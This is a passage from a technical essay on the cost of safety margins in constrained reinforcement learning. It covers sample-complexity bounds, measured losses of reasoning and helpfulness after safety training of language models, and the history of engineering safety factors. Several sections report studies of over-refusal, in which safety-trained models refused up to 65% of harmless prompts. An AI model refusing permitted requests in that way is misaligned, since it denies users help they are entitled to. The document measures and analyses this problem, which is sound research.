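For the relaxed guarantee, the developer can tolerate errors in cost about as large as those in reward. Suppose the cost estimates are off by at most 3ε/8. Step 2 loosened the limit by that amount, so the best policy within the true limit still qualifies in the estimated model. Alternating between policy and multiplier may leave the mixture's estimated cost up to ε/4 above the loosened limit, and its true cost may be up to 3ε/8 above the estimate. These three amounts add up to ε, the violation the guarantee allows.

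For the strict guarantee, the margin Δ must be at least as large as the total error in cost. If the alternation overshoots b − Δ by at most Δ/5 and the cost estimate is off by at most 4Δ/5, the true cost is at most (b − Δ) + Δ/5 + 4Δ/5 = b. A large Δ would require little data, but it would give up too much reward.

The best policy within the true limit has a true cost of at most b, but its estimated cost could be as high as b + Δ. Training accepts only policies with an estimated cost of at most b − Δ. The loss is therefore no more than the loss from tightening the limit by 2Δ in the estimated model, which is at most 2Δλ, where λ is the multiplier at the tighter limit. Keeping this below ε requires a Δ of order ε/λ.

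The Slater margin puts a ceiling on λ. Two policies can differ in reward by at most 1/(1−γ), and dividing this by ζ gives a ceiling of about 1/((1−γ)ζ). (Vaswani and colleagues use roughly twice this, because tightening and estimation error may take up half of the Slater margin.) In the worst case, Δ must therefore be of order

ε / λ ≈ ε(1−γ)ζ

and the developer must estimate the cost at least that precisely. Their proof uses ε(1−γ)ζ/40, although the theorem is stated with 20 in place of 40.

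With N samples for each combination of state and action, the error in the estimated cost is about 1/√((1−γ)³N). To reduce this error to Δ, N must be about 1/((1−γ)³Δ²). Substituting ε(1−γ)ζ for Δ gives 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²), and multiplying by the SA combinations gives the strict bound. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.5, the cost estimate must be 20 times as precise as for the relaxed guarantee, which requires 400 times as much data.

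In the chatbot examples, too, the developer needs a hundred times as much data when the Slater margin, the gap between the limit and the safest policy's harm rate, is ten times smaller. With three policies, a limit of 0.10 and a safest harm rate of 0.05, tightening the limit reduces reward by λ = 40 per unit. With a safest harm rate of 0.095, it reduces reward by λ = 400 per unit. If the developer is willing to lose 0.4 in reward, the rule 2Δλ ≤ 0.4 allows a margin Δ of at most 0.005 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. Measuring a harm rate near 10% to within that margin, with 95% confidence, takes about 14,000 conversations in the first case and 1.4 million in the second.

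A small Slater margin doesn't always require this much data. Without the middle policy, the loss in the second case was only about 29 per unit. The developer could then use a margin of 0.0025, half the Slater margin, and would need about 55,000 conversations. The full 1/ζ² factor applies when λ is near its ceiling.

A developer with a fixed dataset can use the same relationship in reverse. The amount of data determines the error, which determines the smallest safe margin Δ, and the loss in reward is at most about 2Δλ. With a quarter of the data, the margin has to be twice as large, which doubles this bound on the loss.

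### Why a better algorithm would not remove it

Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. In the worst case, any algorithm that offers the strict guarantee needs on the order of SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples.

Suppose that, in the two-policy example, the developer knows everything except whether the free policy's harm rate is 0.30 or 0.31. If it is 0.30, the best mixture uses the free policy for 20% of conversations and earns a reward of 5.2. If it is 0.31, the same mixture has a harm rate of 0.102, which is over the limit. To meet the limit, the developer can then use the free policy for only about 19.2% of conversations, which lowers the reward to 5.15.

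A developer who promises no violation and a reward within 0.04 of the best has to find out which of the two rates is correct. Doing so with a 5% chance of mistaking either rate for the other takes about 23,000 test conversations with the free policy. A developer who is allowed to exceed the limit by 0.002 can use the 20% mixture without running any tests.

The proof uses a baseline problem and SA variants of it, each of which changes one transition probability for a different combination of state and action. Any of these problems could be the real one, so the algorithm must sample every combination enough times to rule out a change there. Vaswani and colleagues choose the numbers so that an error of ε(1−γ)ζ in the cost can make the best policy look unsafe, and rejecting that policy loses about ε in reward.

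### Learning by interaction, and other extensions

A developer using a simulator can start from any state, but a robot learning in a real building has to reach a state before it can try anything there. Liu and colleagues extended the results to this second case in 2026, for episodes of H steps. Their algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for the relaxed guarantee and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for the strict one, with Δ = ζε/(2H).

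The earlier lower bound for learning with a simulator also applies to learning from whole episodes. A simulator can generate whole episodes, so an algorithm that learned from them with less data than the bound allows could be run inside the simulator and would break the bound there. Having to explore therefore does not increase the worst-case amount of data, except by constant and logarithmic factors. But the strict guarantee applies to the final mixture of all the policies used in training. An episode with an expected cost below the limit can offset one above it, so individual training episodes may still be unsafe.

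Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, study systems that run indefinitely, where reward and cost are long-run averages per step. Their bounds replace the horizon with a number M, which combines the time the system takes to settle with the lasting effect of its starting state. The relaxed guarantee requires on the order of SAM/ε² samples, and the strict one SAM/(ε²ζ²). The upper bounds hold only under an extra condition on how much outcomes vary. The full matching lower bound applies only to algorithms that sample every combination of state and action equally often.

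The algorithm also returns a mixture of policies, which matters more for safety here because the system draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. The limit holds on average over the draw, but a developer who deploys a single system could draw a policy that exceeds the limit for as long as the system runs.

With d limits, Buckley and colleagues obtain sample bounds of d·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for the relaxed guarantee and d³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for the strict one. The Slater margin ζ is the largest margin that one policy can keep below all the limits. With three limits, the d³ factor multiplies the strict bound by 27. Buckley and colleagues suspect that this factor is larger than necessary, and they prove no lower bound. Their bound on the lost reward assumes that every Lagrange multiplier can reach its maximum at once, but the Slater margin caps the sum of the multipliers, so a sharper proof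 might remove part of the factor.

All these bounds except the one for long-run averages grow with the horizon and the size of the table of states and actions. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, replace the table with m numerical features and assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in them. Their more general theorem covers any method for solving the unconstrained problem and estimating costs. If the method's error is f, the bound on lost reward is 4f for the relaxed guarantee and 16f/((1−γ)ζ) for the strict one. The extra factor thus comes from the margin, whichever solver the developer uses.

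| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Strict divided by relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 1/((1−γ)²ζ²) |
| Episodes of H steps | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | H²/ζ² |
| Long-run average | SAM/ε² | SAM/(ε²ζ²) | 1/ζ² |
| Simulator, d limits | d·SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | d³·SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | d²/((1−γ)²ζ²) |
| Simulator, m features | m²/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | m²/((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ²) | 1/((1−γ)²ζ²) |

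Apart from the d², the ratio in every setting is one divided by the square of the Slater margin, with the margin measured as a share of the highest possible cost.

### Applying the results to real systems

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), which determines up to a constant factor how much data the corresponding problem takes when there are no limits, describes the simulator setting as "highly idealized". For a chatbot, the number of states alone makes most of these bounds useless. Each different text is a state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The bounds for the version with features don't depend on the number of states, but nobody has shown that a chatbot's rewards and costs are linear in a manageable number of known features.

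The bounds also describe the hardest problems of a given size, and a particular problem may need less data. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows with 1/(Δε) instead of 1/ε², where Δ is a gap that separates the best solution from the alternatives. This result covers only the relaxed guarantee, and the other factors in the bound are much worse. In the case without limits, the bound contains S⁴ where the standard one contains S. With 100 states and γ = 0.9, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than the standard bound only when ε is below about a ten-millionth of Δ.

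Training on related tasks first may help more. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, train in simulation on many variants of a task and then adapt to a new one in the real world. The amount of real-world data needed then depends on a measure of how varied the tasks are, which can be much smaller than SA. The method requires a single policy that stays below the limit by a fixed margin on every variant, and their lower bound still includes the 1/ζ² factor.

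Finally, Vaswani and colleagues assume in their simulator results that the cost function is known, on the grounds that costs are easier to learn than transition probabilities. That is reasonable for a simulated robot with a collision sensor. For a chatbot, costs are harder to learn. The transitions are trivial while it writes an answer, because each new token is added to the end of the text, but nobody has an exact function for harm. The link between margin and reward still holds, since it depends only on the size of the error in the cost. But more data may not reduce that error as the results predict, because extra samples don't correct a cost model that makes the same mistake every time.

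## What tighter safety limits have cost trained models

The reward that a trained model loses to a tighter limit depends on the training method as well as the limit. In the two-policy example, tightening the limit from 0.10 to 0.08 loses 0.48 of reward by moving along the trade-off curve. If better training then raised the cautious policy's reward from 4 to 5 while its harm rate stayed at 0.05, the curve would move, and the best mixture at a limit of 0.08 would earn 5.6, more than the 5.2 previously earned at the looser limit. An experiment that measures how much reward a tighter limit loses therefore has to vary only the limit.

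### Simulated control tasks

Researchers can easily test different safety limits in simulation because they define the quantity being limited. In *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, one task limits the power used by the hands' motors. The researchers trained two algorithms, CPO and CUP, at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, with three runs at each. CPO earned less reward and played less accurately at the two stricter limits than at the two looser ones. CUP showed no consistent pattern and played least accurately at the loosest limit.

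The CUP result probably reflects unfinished training or chance. Any policy that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit can't lower the best achievable reward. Both algorithms finished with average costs above the 4.32 limit, so their results there don't show how much reward a policy that met it would earn.

The same limit can be easy in one task and nearly impossible in another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) applied a cost limit of 20 to several tasks. An algorithm given the true cost achieved a reward of 23.50 in a goal-reaching task, but only 1.81 when it had to push an object and 2.62 when it had to press buttons. In the goal-reaching task, one method that had to infer the cost achieved a reward of just 5.78, with a final cost of 8.20, far below the limit. Another such method achieved 23.41 at a cost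 of 18.50, so most of the first method's lost reward had little to do with the limit.

The reward lost in reaching a given level of safety can depend heavily on the method. In one task in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), three methods all had costs about 91% below those of an unconstrained baseline, but they kept 14%, 20% and 46% of its reward. A developer who had tried only the worst of the three would have concluded that this level of safety required giving up 86% of the reward.

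### Penalties in language models

Experiments on language models more often vary a penalty than a limit. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have the model write several answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost, without changing the model's weights. They set λ on a small sample of prompts so that the average cost just meets the limit.

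On two models with 3 billion parameters, a λ below the calibrated value broke the safety limit, and a λ above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. For one of the models, the calibrated value was 0.6. Raising it to 2.0 lowered helpfulness and made the answers only marginally less harmful, according to models trained to score the two qualities separately. But when a general-purpose chatbot rated the same answers, its ratings hardly changed with λ. Its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models, so it may have been rating overall quality. How much helpfulness a tighter limit appears to sacrifice therefore depends partly on who judges the answers.

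Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with penalties on unsafe answers ranging from 5 to 50. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. Smaller penalties improved safety only a little, and penalties of 40 or more reduced helpfulness without any further gain in harmlessness. If training were exact, a higher penalty would reduce helpfulness only where it also increased safety, so the losses at 40 and above look like a training failure. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that very large penalties make training numerically unstable.

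Pandit and colleagues proposed a fixed-penalty version of Safe RLHF in October 2025, which in principle avoids paying for safety beyond the limit. Their training objective is

maximise R(π) − λ · max(C(π) − b, 0)

The penalty applies only to cost above the limit, so a policy isn't rewarded for going below it. In the two-policy example, any λ above 24 makes the 20% mixture the best choice, whereas an ordinary penalty of 24 leaves every mixture tied. Raising λ to 1,000 doesn't change the best choice, so the developer only needs a λ known to exceed the multiplier.

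Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. With rewards between 0 and 10, a λ of 1,000 would keep the excess harm rate to at most 0.01. They chose a moderate λ by trial, so the theorem may not cover the model they trained. On 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the model's answers to those of Safe RLHF 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. The researchers had also replaced the cost model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

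### Reasoning scores after safety training

The largest reported losses come from reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions, each paired with a safe response. They used two sets of examples, one with a short fixed thought and a blunt refusal, and the other with lengthy reasoning about the question.

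| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoned examples | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After blunt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on the reasoned examples lost about a quarter of a point of reasoning for each point of harm removed. Moving from that model to the blunt-refusal model lost about 0.8 points of reasoning for each further point of harm removed. This resembles the growing loss that theory predicts as limits tighten, but the training data changed along with the strictness, so the rows aren't points on one curve. On another 32-billion-parameter model, training on the reasoned examples lowered a graduate-level science score from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

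Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, varied the amount of safety training instead. They trained a related 7-billion-parameter model on blunt refusals, and its reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as they increased the number of examples from 100 to 600.

Much of the safety gain needed far less data. Ten blunt refusals raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and 1,000 raised it to 99.5%.

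### Refusals of harmless requests

Safety training can also make a model refuse requests that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Before safety training, Xie and colleagues' model answered all the harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test for this problem. After training on ten blunt refusals, it answered 51.8% of them. After 1,000, it answered 49.8%, so stopping at ten would have avoided very little of the loss.

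The choice of examples mattered more. With another dataset, the model answered 81.2% of the harmless prompts after training on all 959 examples, but only 43.8% after training on ten of them, all harmful prompts. The full set also taught the model to judge some requests harmless and answer them.

### A classifier's threshold as a margin

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and add a classifier, a separate model that scores each request for harm and blocks those above a threshold. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the developer can accept at most 10 of those getting through.

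| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90 | 99 (1%) |
| 0.5 | 97 | 495 (5%) |

A threshold of 0.8 just meets the requirement. Lowering it to 0.5 adds a margin by blocking seven more harmful requests, but it also blocks 396 more harmless ones, or about 57 for each extra harmful one. The classifier's trade-off curve plots harmful requests blocked against harmless requests blocked at every threshold. The curve usually flattens as the threshold falls, because higher thresholds already catch the obvious harmful requests, so each increase in the margin blocks more harmless requests than the last. A better classifier has a higher curve and might block 97 harmful requests while blocking only 99 harmless ones.

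Pandit and colleagues had human experts and two cost models judge Safe RLHF's answers to 1,000 prompts. The original cost model passed 94 answers as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The replacement passed 786, and the experts agreed on 714. The original had therefore flagged at least 628 safe answers as harmful, but it passed only 8 unsafe answers, against 72 for the replacement. Each cost model was tested at only one threshold, so these results may not show which has the better trade-off between flagging safe answers and passing unsafe ones.

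Both let through roughly one unsafe answer for every ten safe ones, so a more lenient threshold might have brought the original close to the replacement. XSTest gives better evidence that the trade-off itself improved, because the replacement did better there on both harmless and harmful prompts.

*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) sets a threshold from data. The researchers tuned the threshold on 500 prompts and tested it on 500 others, over 30 random splits, for harm budgets from 0.10 to 0.60. The results traced a trade-off frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers used only prompts whose two answers differed in severity of harm and whose more helpful answer was not the safer one. Only 3,552 of about 90,000 prompts met these criteria, so the frontier describes the hardest few percent of cases.

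Checking answers at run time also takes computing power. Choosing the best of several answers requires generating all of them, and Pandit and colleagues' run-time method uses ten.

### Uneven slack behind an average

Suppose half of a chatbot's prompts are about medicine and half about chemistry, with harm rates of 0.02 and 0.18. The average is 0.10, which just meets the limit. But the chemistry answers are 0.08 above the limit and the medical answers are 0.08 below it, perhaps because the model refuses medical questions it could safely answer. A training margin of 0.02 may not fix this. Training reduces harm where doing so loses the least reward, so it might lower the rates to 0 and 0.16, with chemistry still above the limit.

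*Every Sample Counts*, published in July 2026, gives each training example its own limit and its own multiplier. In its safety experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe model. The probability of a refusal had to be above one threshold on every harmful prompt and below another on every harmless one. The finished model refused all the harmful test prompts and lost 5% on a measure of helpfulness. Models trained with limits on the average across examples lost 9% at the same refusal rate.

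In a different task, ranking search results, the researchers found that a stricter average limit did not remove the worst violations. A larger fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but also left the largest ones in place. A developer who relies on a margin below an average limit may therefore gain little protection against the most dangerous violations.

In principle, limits on every sample can't do better on the average objective than an equally strict average limit, because they rule out more policies. Yet in the safety experiment, the model with per-sample limits drifted about half as far from the helpful model as the one with an average limit (0.19 against 0.38). If the limits were equally strict, the advantage must come from the training process or from how well the results carry over to new prompts. The researchers argue that a single multiplier penalises easy prompts too much and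 hard ones too little. However, the multipliers in their own method belong to the training examples, so they provide no guarantee for any particular new prompt.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, requiring it to compare well with a reference model's. Several versions of the method that give extra weight to the worst cases beat Safe RLHF on harmlessness for unfamiliar prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes the limit more reliable but still applies it to the average cost.

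Sharing a limit between groups can cause problems even when the limit isn't on harm. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), a single limit on how far the model could drift from the starting model covered both harmful and harmless prompts. One form of safety training then changed the model's reasoning on harmless prompts as well, which made its answers less helpful and worsened over-refusal.

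### Whether the loss is a price or a training fault

These results could mean that safety itself reduces capability, or that most of the measured loss comes from crude training and will shrink as methods improve. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) contains evidence for both readings. Halving the weight on harmful training examples made the model answer more harmless requests on most tests, but lowered its safety score from 0.96 to 0.86 on one benchmark and from 0.98 to 0.88 on another. A method that removes a few refusal-related directions from the training updates reduced wrong refusals by a comparable amount overall with almost no loss of safety, scoring 0.95 and 0.98 on the same two benchmarks.

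In the per-sample experiment, tighter limits also moved the trained model further from the helpful model. As the researchers loosened the limits, this drift fell from 0.20 to 0.12 and then 0.09, but the share of harmless answers also fell, from 96% to 77% and then 60%. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier work that better methods reduce the loss of general ability but still leave a slight loss.

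Xie and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that crude safety training can weaken a model's reasoning. They suspected that safety examples written by other models pull a model away from its own way of reasoning, so they had the model rephrase the examples before training on them. With one dataset, rephrasing raised the average reasoning score from 21.1% to 42.3% and left the safety score at 98.4%. With blunt refusals, it raised reasoning from 18.5% to 48.7%, but safety fell from 99.5% to 96.3%, so some of that gain may come from the model being less strict.

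Both reasoning scores were still below the 57.8% the model had before safety training. In another run, the researchers used the rephrased refusals to train only a small set of added parameters. The model then scored 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety, with no measured loss of reasoning. I would want to see that result repeated, because what appears to be the same setting gave 16.4% accuracy in one of their experiments and 29.0% in another.

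Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *SAVeR²* across a wide range of model sizes. They train on safety, mathematics and coding together, and when a safety update would lower reasoning performance, they remove the conflicting part. In a model with 7 billion parameters, average general ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, while the safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%. At 14 billion parameters, general ability rose slightly. At 671 billion, a general-knowledge score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Chen and colleagues' method, which adjusts a model's internal state only when it leaves a learned safe region, also preserved general-knowledge scores on models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

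Refusals of harmless prompts have been harder to eliminate. Sun and colleagues compared several training methods on three sets of harmless prompts and two sets of harmful ones, apparently using the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 52% |
| SafeChain | 2% | 59% |
| R1-Act | 49% | 79% |
| STAR-1 | 35% | 94% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 65% | 97% |
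| SAVeR², without harmless examples | 48% | 99% |
| SAVeR², with harmless examples | 22% | 96% |

R1-Act refuses more harmless prompts than STAR-1 and is also less safe, so its extra refusals bring no safety benefit. The same is true of RealSafe-R1 compared with the first version of SAVeR². Adding harmless examples to SAVeR² cut wrong refusals by 25 points and lowered safety by 3 points.

I think the evidence suggests that crude training caused most of the large reasoning losses, since later methods reached similar safety scores with little or no loss. Tightening safety limits can still involve a trade-off, though. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for a setup that picks the best of four answers. This improved the achievable combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the developer still had to choose a balance between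 the two.

In Sun and colleagues' comparison, the safest models still refused far more harmless prompts than the untrained one did. The 22% in the table is higher than ordinary users would see, because such tests over-represent harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. But a stricter limit is most likely to affect these prompts, and a developer who checks only reasoning scores would miss the extra refusals.

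## How engineers chose their safety factors

Structural engineers have deliberately left slack in their designs for well over a century. They express it as a safety factor, which is the load a structure can bear divided by the heaviest load they expect it to carry. If a crane cable breaks at 15 tonnes and its designers expect at most 10, the safety factor is 1.5.

In everyday use, the margin of safety is the difference between the two loads, here 5 tonnes. Aerospace engineers usually mean the strength left over after applying a required factor:

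margin of safety = strength / (required factor × expected load) − 1

If a cable is expected to carry 10 tonnes and the required factor is 1.5, it must hold 15 tonnes. A cable that breaks at 18 tonnes then has a margin of 18/15 − 1 = 0.2. One that breaks at 15 tonnes has a margin of zero, although it could carry 50% more than the expected load. The training margin Δ is a margin in the everyday sense, the gap between the limit and the level the policy is trained to. Training a chatbot to a harm rate of 0.08 when the limit is 0.10 leaves a margin of 0.02, which corresponds to a factor of 0.10/0.08 = 1.25.

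### Iron bridges and boilers

Nineteenth-century engineers chose their factors mostly by judgment. Fidler, in *Safe Or Working Stresses For Cast Iron Wrought Iron And Steel*, lists values that leading authorities recommended, including these:

| Structure | Load | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Cast-iron water tanks | steady | 4 |
| Cast-iron pillars | steady | 6 |
| Cast-iron pillars exposed to sideways shocks | moving | 10 |
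| Wrought-iron girders | steady | 3 |
| Wrought-iron girders | moving | 6 |
| Steel bridges | mixed | 4 |

The larger values generally go to brittle material and to loads that move or strike. Fidler otherwise advises engineers to vary the factor by judgment and experience, or to use the table if they have neither. *Machinists' and Draftsmen's Handbook* gives the same grounds for values from 4 to 40. Metal stays bent once the stress passes its elastic limit, which Fidler puts at about half the breaking strength. The factor therefore had to be above 2, but the elastic limit gave engineers no reason to prefer 4 to 6.

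Engineers' experience was little help when the loads were new. In May 1847 a cast-iron railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester collapsed under a train, killing five people. Engineers had been building similar bridges successfully for about fifteen years, but Petroski (1994), in *Success Syndrome*, notes that this one was at the outer limit of size for its type, and was less rigid and had a lower safety factor than its predecessors. *The Dee Railway Bridge Disaster of 1847* (An Engineer's Aspect, 2009) puts the factor at 1.5. Five inches of newly laid ballast had also added weight to the girders.

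A month later, according to Hansard, the House of Commons heard that engineers had enough experience of cast iron under steady pressure but needed experiments on heavy weights passing at speed. Petroski (2007) recounts that the inquest jury feared all of the hundred or so similar bridges were unsafe. The National Railway Museum says engineers propped up bridges of the same kind, including one at York.

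A royal commission then asked prominent designers what safety factor to use. Their answers ranged from 3 to 7, and the commission settled on 6, according to a lecturer's retelling in *1849-1850 Royal Commission bridge safety factor study*. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, one of the engineers consulted, objected to any fixed rules. He thought they would hold back improvements and that an incompetent engineer could follow them all and still blunder.

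Boilermakers had a similar argument over the first boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), published in 1914. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes how one manufacturer's engineer fought the society over it. The code set the safety factor for new boilers at 5. Later committees recognised that part of such a large factor was there because engineers did not know the actual stresses, and that better stress analysis could replace that part.

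### How aircraft came to use 1.5

Extra strength has a greater drawback in an aircraft, because the added weight leaves less capacity for fuel and payload. Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s, American designers used a nominal factor of 2.0. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, traces how that figure fell to 1.5, drawing on the more detailed history in Muller and Schmid's *Factor of Safety* (1978).

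The factor of 2.0 was supposed to be the ratio between the load a structure had to withstand and the greatest load it would probably meet. But no rule limited how hard pilots could fly. In 1924 James Doolittle subjected an Army fighter to 7.8 g, or 7.8 times its own weight. The design load was 8.5 g, so the ratio was only 1.09. The Army then raised the design load for fighters to 12 g. In tests reported in 1930, a fighter designed for that load reached 9 g, a ratio of 1.33. Muller and Schmid conclude that the factor of 2.0 had been more of an opinion, based on limited data.

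In the same tests, the loads measured on the fighter's tail were about two thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the factor ought to be 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. Another assumed a factor of 1.5 and found that the measurements fitted it. The data could not settle which factor was right, because each report assumed one from the start.

The US Army Air Corps adopted a safety factor of 1.5 for tail loads in 1930 and made it a formal design requirement in March 1934. US airworthiness rules still require it for airliners unless they specify otherwise. Engineers multiply the limit load, the largest load they expect in service, by this factor to get the ultimate load, which the structure must withstand.

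Zipay and colleagues find no single origin for the 1.5 factor of safety. Aircraft whose designs implied that factor were flying safely, and *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft* (Modlin and Zipay, 2014) adds that nobody could justify it statistically at the time. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps structural specification, later described its origin as "an opinion" about what normal flying involved. F. R. Shanley, who worked for the civil aviation authority, thought the ratio mattered only because it did not penalize existing aircraft.

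The factor of 1.5 predates the aluminium alloy that is popularly thought to explain it. That alloy breaks at 1.5 times the stress at which it permanently deforms, but the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when the alloy came into use. The same ratio for the previous alloy was about 1.7.

The Air Corps didn't raise the requirement to cover the highest loads on record. Doing so would have meant a design load of 15.75 g, which it judged wasn't worth the extra weight and lost performance. Zipay and colleagues estimate the effect on weight from a study of aluminium aeroplanes built between 1930 and 1950, in which structural weight was proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604. By their estimate, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves about 4% of structural weight, and lowering it to 1.25 saves about 10.5%.

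This weight is the engineer's counterpart of the multiplier λ, the reward lost per unit of tightening. Because the power is below 1, each increase in the safety factor adds slightly less weight than the one before, but each tightening of a policy's limit reduces the reward by at least as much as the last.

Spacecraft engineers used lower factors. A study for the booster of the X-20, a planned US Air Force spaceplane, proposed factors of 1.4 against breaking and 1.1 against permanent deformation. NASA programmes later accepted the 1.4 without the 1.1. To make up for the lower factor, engineers made overloads less likely by updating the steering software on launch day to suit the winds, restricting manoeuvres during re-entry, and using flight measurements to correct their structural models. In the 1990s a NASA working group agreed on 1.4 as the minimum for metal structures on both crewed and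 uncrewed flights, because a lower factor would have saved too little weight to justify the added risk.

### What the factor covers

Zipay and colleagues wrote their history partly because they kept meeting engineers who relied on the factor for the wrong things. They name three things it is meant to cover:

- accidental loads above the limit load
- bending above the limit load that could endanger the structure
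- parts that are within tolerance but thinner than the stress analysis assumed

They also name four things it does not cover:

- errors in the structural analysis or computer model
- poor design
- statistical variation in the strength of materials
- manufacturing mistakes, such as misdrilled holes or the wrong fasteners

Earlier engineers had a different view of what the factor should cover. Ebner (1957) wrote in *The Problem of Structural Safety with Particular Reference to Safety Requirements* that it should cover inaccurate stress calculations, scatter in material strength, and imperfect manufacture. In 1939 the head of the Air Corps structures branch considered lowering the factor, but dropped the idea after hearing that it was tied to uncertainties including metal fatigue and errors in stress analysis. The views differ partly because designers now allow for material variation separately,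 by using strength values that meet a statistical standard before they apply the factor.

The disagreement matters because different teams can use up the same slack. Suppose an aircraft part has a safety factor of 1.5. The analysts underestimate the stress by a factor of 1.2, the pilot exceeds the expected load by a factor of 1.2, and the part is weaker than assumed by a factor of 1.1. The part would survive any two of these errors, but all three multiply to 1.58, which exceeds the safety factor, so it breaks.

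A safety factor also means little without the load it multiplies. Germany's 1936 rules required a factor of 1.8, against 1.5 in the United States. But for very heavy aircraft, Ebner calculates that the limit load was 2 g in Germany and 2.5 g in the United States, so the ultimate loads were 3.6 g and 3.75 g, and the American requirement was slightly stricter. Two AI developers who both train with a margin of 0.02 may likewise differ in strictness if one measures harm on ordinary conversations and the other on deliberate attacks.

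Engineers can also keep using a safety factor where the original reasons for it don't apply. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, NASA allowed engineers to certify changes to some Air Force payloads by calculation alone if they used a factor of 2.0. The original payloads had already passed tests to their ultimate loads. Other projects adopted the figure, and it often became a de facto rule for structures that nobody had tested at all. Zipay and colleagues reject this practice because a high factor can't make up for a misunderstood load path or a brittle material.

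An aircraft's actual strength may be greater or less than the requirement. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The people aboard felt up to 5 g, more than the 3.75 g that the American rule for heavy aircraft implies, yet the aircraft landed safely. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji when turbulence took it far beyond its design limit.

### From a factor to a probability

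Gusts encouraged engineers to think in probabilities, because a pilot can avoid a violent pull-up but has little control over the wind. According to Ebner, the German researchers Küssner and Thalau proposed in 1932 that engineers derive the required strength from load statistics and define safety as a sufficiently low probability of failure. German researchers then recorded gust loads on regular routes, and A. G. Pugsley made similar proposals in England in 1939.

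Zipay and colleagues give a deliberately simple model of how the factor affects that probability. They assume that every aircraft breaks at exactly its ultimate load and that loads follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the limit load is three standard deviations above zero, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking load at 4.5 standard deviations.

| Safety factor | Breaking load, in standard deviations | Chance that a load exceeds it |
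|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 1.25 | 3.75 | 1 in 11,300 |
| 1.4 | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 1 in 294,000 |

In this model, reducing the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 saves 4% in weight but makes failure about four times as likely.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the distribution far from the centre, where data are scarcest. If the chance of exceeding a load falls exponentially as the load increases, and is still 1 in 740 at the limit load, a factor of 1.5 leaves a failure chance of about 1 in 20,000, roughly fifteen times the normal model's figure. Ebner reports that gust measurements from the early 1950s formed a straight line on logarithmic scales, which a normal distribution would not.

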